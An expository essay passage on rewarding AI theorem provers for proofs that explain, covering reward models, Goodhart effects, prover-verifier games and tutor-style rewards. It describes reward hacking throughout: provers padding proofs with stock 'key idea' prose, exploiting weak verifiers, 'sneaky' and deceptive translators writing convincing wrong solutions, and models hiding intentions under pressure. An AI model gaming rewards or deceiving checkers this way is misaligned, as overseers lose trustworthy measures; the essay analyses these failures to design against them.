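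Compressibility and cognitive simplicity relate more closely to the limits on readers' working memory and background knowledge that Inglis and Mejía-Ramos describe. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) explicitly targets working memory, for proofs in another formal language. Readers need to be able to follow a proof before it can explain anything to them. A proof that does well on both measures is easier to follow, but the case-by-case proof also does well on both.

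Adaptivity may be useful for more than benchmarking. Von Koch wanted a geometric reason where Weierstrass had given a formula, and a highly adaptive model could supply either on request. But the user would have to know which method to ask for, and with a new theorem it may be that nobody knows which method explains it.

The people who compared proofs for ProofRank also judged insightfulness, which the benchmark leaves out. They counted a proof as insightful if it introduced ideas or techniques that readers can use elsewhere, which is close to Avigad's account of understanding. They agreed with one another on insightfulness 85% of the time, more often than on any other quality. Yet their judgements of it were only weakly correlated with those of cognitive simplicity, at 0.28, and essentially unrelated to those of conciseness. An AI judge could compare proofs for insightfulness directly, but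 ProofRank reports no test of whether its choices would match people's.

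## Training a prover to be understood

Although every available measure of explanation is imperfect, a developer could still add one to a prover's reward. Let C be 1 if Lean accepts a proof and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be a score from 0 to 1 for how well the proof explains its theorem. The simplest combined reward is

C + λU,

where the weight λ sets how much explanation counts. With λ = 0, this is a correctness reward.

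A small weight λ on U may achieve little. The toy prover discussed earlier starts with probability 0.1 of an explanatory proof, 0.5 of a brute-force proof and 0.4 of failure. Suppose U is 1 for the explanatory proof and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.5, one policy-gradient step still raises the odds of the brute-force proof over the explanatory one from 5:1 to about 5.5:1. These odds fall only if λ is above about 1.14. Once the prover hardly ever fails, any positive weight favours the explanatory proof, but by then the prover may hardly ever produce one.

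A large weight can also make a false argument score higher than a correct proof. With λ = 2, a false argument with full marks for explanation would score 2, while a correct proof that explained nothing would score 1. Developers can prevent this by counting U only when Lean accepts the proof, which makes the reward C(1 + λU). But Lean checks only the formal proof, so if U also depends on the accompanying prose, a prover could still be rewarded for a misleading explanation of a correct proof.

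Choosing U is the hard part. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) warns that rewarding correctness may encourage safe, verbose proofs, but that rewarding a proof for being different could favour wrong or even wordier ones. Requiring proofs to pass Lean's checker would remove the wrong ones but not the wordy ones.

### Learning from mathematicians' choices

One option is to train a reward model, a language model that predicts which of two proofs a mathematician would judge more explanatory. The model gives each proof a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit mathematicians' choices, as in the Bradley–Terry model. It can then score a new proof in seconds. The main cost is collecting the mathematicians' comparisons, and developers would need new ones as the prover's style changed.

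Existing reward models are no substitute. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests them on 250 pairs of formal proofs, but it creates the worse proof in each pair by inserting errors. A reward model could do well on this test without being able to rank two accepted proofs.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how well weak models could finish a problem when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. They then scored the same reasoning with three existing reward models. On problems that all the stronger models had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped the weak models.

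A prover could earn a high score from a reward model by writing good prose. It might learn to announce a "key idea" in every proof, whether or not there is one. The judges in the 2021 study preferred the elementary proof to a more detailed version of the same algebra, so a reward model trained on such choices might also favour proofs that leave things out. If Lean checks a separate formal proof, the prover isn't penalised for omitting the hardest step from the prose.

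### Why optimising a measure weakens it

A reward model can predict mathematicians' choices accurately before the prover is trained and badly afterwards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs explain their theorems, and a reward model gives top marks to 80 of those and 18 of the others. About 82% of the proofs with top marks then explain their theorems, which would look impressive in a test.

Suppose that a few of the 18 got their marks because of a stock paragraph about the "real reason" for the theorem. The prover can add that paragraph to any proof, but to explain a new theorem it usually has to find a new idea. Training therefore reinforces the paragraph on thousands of theorems. If the prover ends up adding it everywhere without changing its arguments, all 1,000 proofs get top marks, but only 10% explain their theorems.

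This is how Goodhart's law works in reinforcement learning. The people who fitted the measure checked it on the proofs that existed at the time, and training then pushes the prover towards proofs that the measure scores wrongly. Developers can limit this by stopping early, penalising drift from the original model, or collecting new judgements and refitting the measure. They also need some human judgements that never enter the reward, because otherwise a rising score would look like success even if the proofs were no easier to understand.

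### A weaker model as the checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They used primary-school arithmetic word problems with known answers.

The training is a game between a prover and a verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones. The prover then earns rewards for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but these must be right when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier trains on these solutions too, so it practises rejecting convincing mistakes.

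For comparison, they trained the prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right, and became slower and less accurate as this training went on. After the game, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

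The prover became clearer but less accurate. It was right about 60% of the time when trained with the game, compared with 80% when trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated it, because they had the prover use the same text for its working and its finished solution.

This is the best evidence that training for an AI reader can help human readers, though the problems were easy and the contractors only had to find mistakes. Checking a proof is also different from understanding why the theorem is true. A weak model can easily check all 16 divisions in the case-by-case proof about calculator numbers. A prover could raise its score by splitting every argument into tiny steps, which wouldn't explain the theorem. Once Lean has accepted a proof, readers no longer need to check it.

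Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover with the verifier's score as its only reward. They stopped when fewer than 20% of its answers were right, retrained the verifier on the wrong solutions it had scored highly, and started again. In later rounds the prover generally took longer to learn to exploit the verifier, and with some verifiers it failed to do so within the full 8,000 steps. Retraining a verifier can therefore make it harder to exploit. But in a pilot study with design flaws, human judges did not become noticeably better at assessing the solutions.

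The researchers could detect this gaming because they knew the right answers, but there is no answer key for explanations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, handwritten verifier questions the model about each answer and must reject false claims from every possible prover. Lean's kernel gives a similar guarantee for formal proofs, but it is hard to see how anyone could write such a verifier for explanations.

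### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer and training another to write it up. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system with small, older models. They trained a solver for correctness and then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote the solver's solutions for a weaker verifier, and a deceptive version of the translator wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers.

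The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, so the rewriting barely reduced accuracy. A single prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that part of this gap may be because the single prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. They did not test the translations on people.

In one of their examples, readers borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the translator wrote that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, then gave the correct answer, 168, without showing the step 42 + 126. The deceptive translator gave the same two numbers and answered 126, so a reader who looked only at the working would have more reason to believe the wrong answer.

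Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it has the same final answer as the original. This test doesn't work for proofs, because every proof of a theorem ends with that theorem. A translation could pass while describing any argument for the theorem, including a tidy one that the formal proof doesn't use.

An explanation that is unfaithful to the formal proof can still be useful. If the formal proof about calculator numbers uses `decide`, a literal translation can only report 16 divisions, while an algebraic argument would explain the theorem. The new argument must be correct, and a developer can test this by requiring a second formal proof that follows it. Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to know which ideas a long proof depends on.

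Kambhamettu and colleagues had to match prose with Lean in this way to build their software for exploring proofs. For one proof, the software recovered 19 of the 22 links between steps. Matching failed on a proof that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. The written proof factors n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof replaces n with 2k + 1. The two arguments are nearly the same, since substituting 2k + 1 for n turns the factors into 2k + 2 and 2k. A mismatch in structure is therefore a reason to check the explanation more closely, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

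Farmer uses the term "autoexplanation" for turning a formal proof written to certify a theorem into mathematics written to communicate it. He thinks translating formal proofs into English is relatively easy but doesn't solve the problem, because the English version would still focus on certification. Autoexplanation also requires knowing the surrounding mathematics and the intended readers. Farmer proposed the idea in July 2026 without building a system, and expected the work to need human creativity for the foreseeable future. Four months later, Liu's written proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that AI tools can already do much of this work, though a person directed them and few readers have had time to say what they learned.

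### Rewarding what a reader gains

On Avigad's account, a proof explains if it leaves readers able to do more. A developer could test a reader on related problems before and after reading a proof, and use the improvement as U. A common formula is

U = (after − before) / (1 − before),

where both numbers are success rates. If a reader solves 4 of 16 problems before and 10 of 16 after, U is 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. Human readers would be far too slow for training, so the reader would have to be another model.

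Researchers have built systems with rewards like this, but the best-documented ones are teachers and tutors rather than theorem provers. *WST* (2025) describes a teacher model that earns a reward when its instructions improve a student model's performance on the same problem. The teacher could do well under that reward alone by giving the student the answer.

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a teacher model both a problem and its solution and asked for an explanation. The reward was higher if the explanation made the solution more probable to a student model. A teacher could get this reward by repeating the solution, so they added a penalty for steps that would be improbable to the student model given only the problem and the earlier steps.

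Their method produced good training material. Students that learned from a small teacher's explanations averaged 49.5% on three tests, compared with 46.6% for students that learned from edited reasoning by much larger models. But the penalty could do harm in proofs, because the step that explains a theorem is often one that a reader wouldn't have expected, such as the move to Gaussian integers in the proof about sums of two squares.

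*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes the most careful version so far, a mathematics tutor. After each conversation, the student model tries a new variant of the problem, seeing only its own notes and not the tutor's messages. An AI judge also checks the conversation, and the tutor gets a penalty if it said anything false or gave away the solution. The researchers trained more versions of a small tutor, each missing one of these features.

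| Training | Student's gain | Conversations in which the tutor handed over the solution | Tutor's reply preferred to a human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No penalties | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's messages not hidden | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The last row's figures for gain and handovers are unreliable because many of those conversations were cut short. The preferences come from a separate AI judge, and the researchers trained each version only once.

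The student gained about as much from tutors that gave away solutions as from tutors that didn't, because it could copy a solution into its notes. Macina and colleagues write that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". The measure also missed later benefits. A larger tutor stopped setting independent work altogether, because that work would have helped only with problems beyond the one in the test.

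A prover could coach its readers in a similar way. Suppose readers of a proof that √2 is irrational are then tested on √12, √36 and other roots. The prover could add the rule that a whole number's square root is irrational if any prime occurs an odd number of times in the number's factorisation. A reader could then get every answer right without knowing why the rule works. It would be harder to coach readers to find a missing step or say where the proof uses unique factorisation. But each theorem would need its own questions, and a prover that practised on enough of them might learn which kinds to expect.

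Testing also takes a lot of computation. If the prover writes 32 proofs of a theorem and the reader gives 16 answers after each, the reader must produce 512 answers every time the prover trains on that theorem. And a capable model may already be able to answer every test question about a familiar theorem, so no proof could improve its score.

Roytburg and colleagues measured how much a stronger model's reasoning helps weak models finish the original problem, so they didn't need to write new questions. They gave the weak models longer and longer portions of the reasoning and averaged their success rate. Putting the answer in the first line would raise this average, so a second measure checks whether successes are spread across the text. The most accurate of the 12 stronger models ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped. These texts were the models' working rather than finished explanations,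 but the result suggests that a more accurate model's reasoning isn't necessarily more useful to a weaker reader.

### Compressing a library

Kitcher's theory suggests a reward that involves no reader. A proof would score highly if its lemmas and methods made a library of proofs shorter. Suppose it takes 30 lines to prove that a single root, such as √2, is irrational, and 50 lines to prove a general theorem, after which each root takes one more line. Using the general theorem would lengthen a library that covers only √2 from 30 lines to 51, but shorten one that covers ten roots from 300 lines to 60.

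LEGO-Prover already builds a library of lemmas as it works. A compression reward would train a prover to recognize which lemmas were worth keeping. There seems to be room for improvement, since OpenAI's Lean proofs save much less space through reuse than Mathlib's do.

To compute the reward, a program would have to rewrite other proofs to use each new lemma and recompile them. The benefit may also come late, because a general theorem about roots looks wasteful until the library covers several roots. Developers could estimate the benefit on theorems they had set aside, but they would have to guess which theorems mathematicians will care about.

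A prover could compress a library without explaining anything in it, for example by relying on `decide` or, in geometry, on coordinates, which are already a problem for Kitcher's theory. A prover that also chose its own theorems could add hundreds of near copies of one result, so that a single lemma appeared to shorten the library a great deal. Kitcher's requirement that patterns be stringent is meant to exclude such tricks, but a program would need an exact definition of stringency. Still, compression is the only one of these rewards that would directly credit an idea for connecting many theorems.

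### During the search or afterwards

All of these rewards could apply during the search for a proof or later, when a model writes it up. Rewarding explanation during the search can change which argument the prover finds. It might preserve a promising but rare idea that would have disappeared under a correctness reward. The prover would probably also miss some solutions that it could have found through less legible arguments, a loss called the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues add that pressure on a model's reasoning might encourage it to hide its intentions.

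Explaining a proof afterwards leaves the prover free to use any method. The explainer starts from a theorem that is certainly true, and Lean can check any new argument it proposes. Sernau's much shorter proofs of the Riemann hypothesis were found this way. But the explainer may fail to find a better argument, as people have so far failed to do for the four-colour theorem.

Some people think developers needn't do anything special, because later models will explain any proof on request. Verified proofs remain valid, and models keep getting better at mathematics and writing. Today's models can already do much more when asked than they do by default. In one of Macina and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 out of 1 for pushing students to reason rigorously. When the prompt described what the test rewarded, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the specially trained tutor given the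 same prompt. If a request can have this much effect, building explanation into the search may be unnecessary.

This is a good argument against accepting a large legibility tax now. U is still needed, because how later models explain will depend on what their training rewarded. The high scores came from an AI judge applying the criteria in the prompt, so they show that the model can follow a description of good teaching. For a new theorem, nobody may be able to describe the right explanation in advance. A user who asks for an explanation also has to judge whether the answer explains the theorem or only sounds as if it does.

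For most theorems, it seems best to reward the prover only for correctness while it searches for a proof, and to explain the proof afterwards, using Lean to check the new argument. Rewarding explanation during the search makes more sense for problems that mathematicians chose because they hoped to learn from the solution.

### Whether the measure needs a reader

Most of these candidates for U depend on who the reader is. A reward model reflects the judgments of the mathematicians who made the comparisons, checkability depends on the verifier, and a gain in ability depends on the student.

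How much a text helps its reader can depend more on the reader than on the text. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) paired different student models with different teacher models on four kinds of task, including competition mathematics. The choice of student accounted for 80% to 96% of the variation in improvement, and including the choice of teacher accounted for a further 1% to 13%. For a given student, the best teacher still led to a success rate 9 to 16 percentage points higher, on average, than the worst.

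Readers may gain different amounts from the same texts and still agree on which text is better, and a reward depends on that agreement. Roytburg and colleagues found that two weak models ranked the stronger models' reasoning in nearly the same order, with a correlation of about 0.90, but both readers were small language models. The measure also failed to predict how well weak models could spot mistakes on graduate-level science questions, probably because the weak models lacked the necessary facts. It could fail in the same way for a research proof that relies on theory the reader doesn't know.

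The verifier's ability matters too. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, a verifier built with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and when it had equal power the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Each verifier set a different standard for "easy to check", and only some of those standards led to text that suited people.

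A developer could average over several kinds of reader, but would have to decide how much weight to give each kind. Suppose the proof with Gaussian integers gives number theorists a gain of 0.6 and school students nothing, while a simpler proof gives them 0.1 and 0.3. If both groups count equally, the Gaussian proof has the higher average, 0.3 compared with 0.2. If students count three times as much, the simpler proof has the higher average, 0.25 compared with 0.15.

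Library compression doesn't require specifying a reader, but someone still has to choose the library, and its shortest version may not suit any reader. It is more practical to tell the prover who the reader is and reward it for how much that reader gains from the proof. One model could then learn to write different proofs for a number theorist and a student. Developers would still have to check that real number theorists and students gain from the same proofs as the models used in their place during training.
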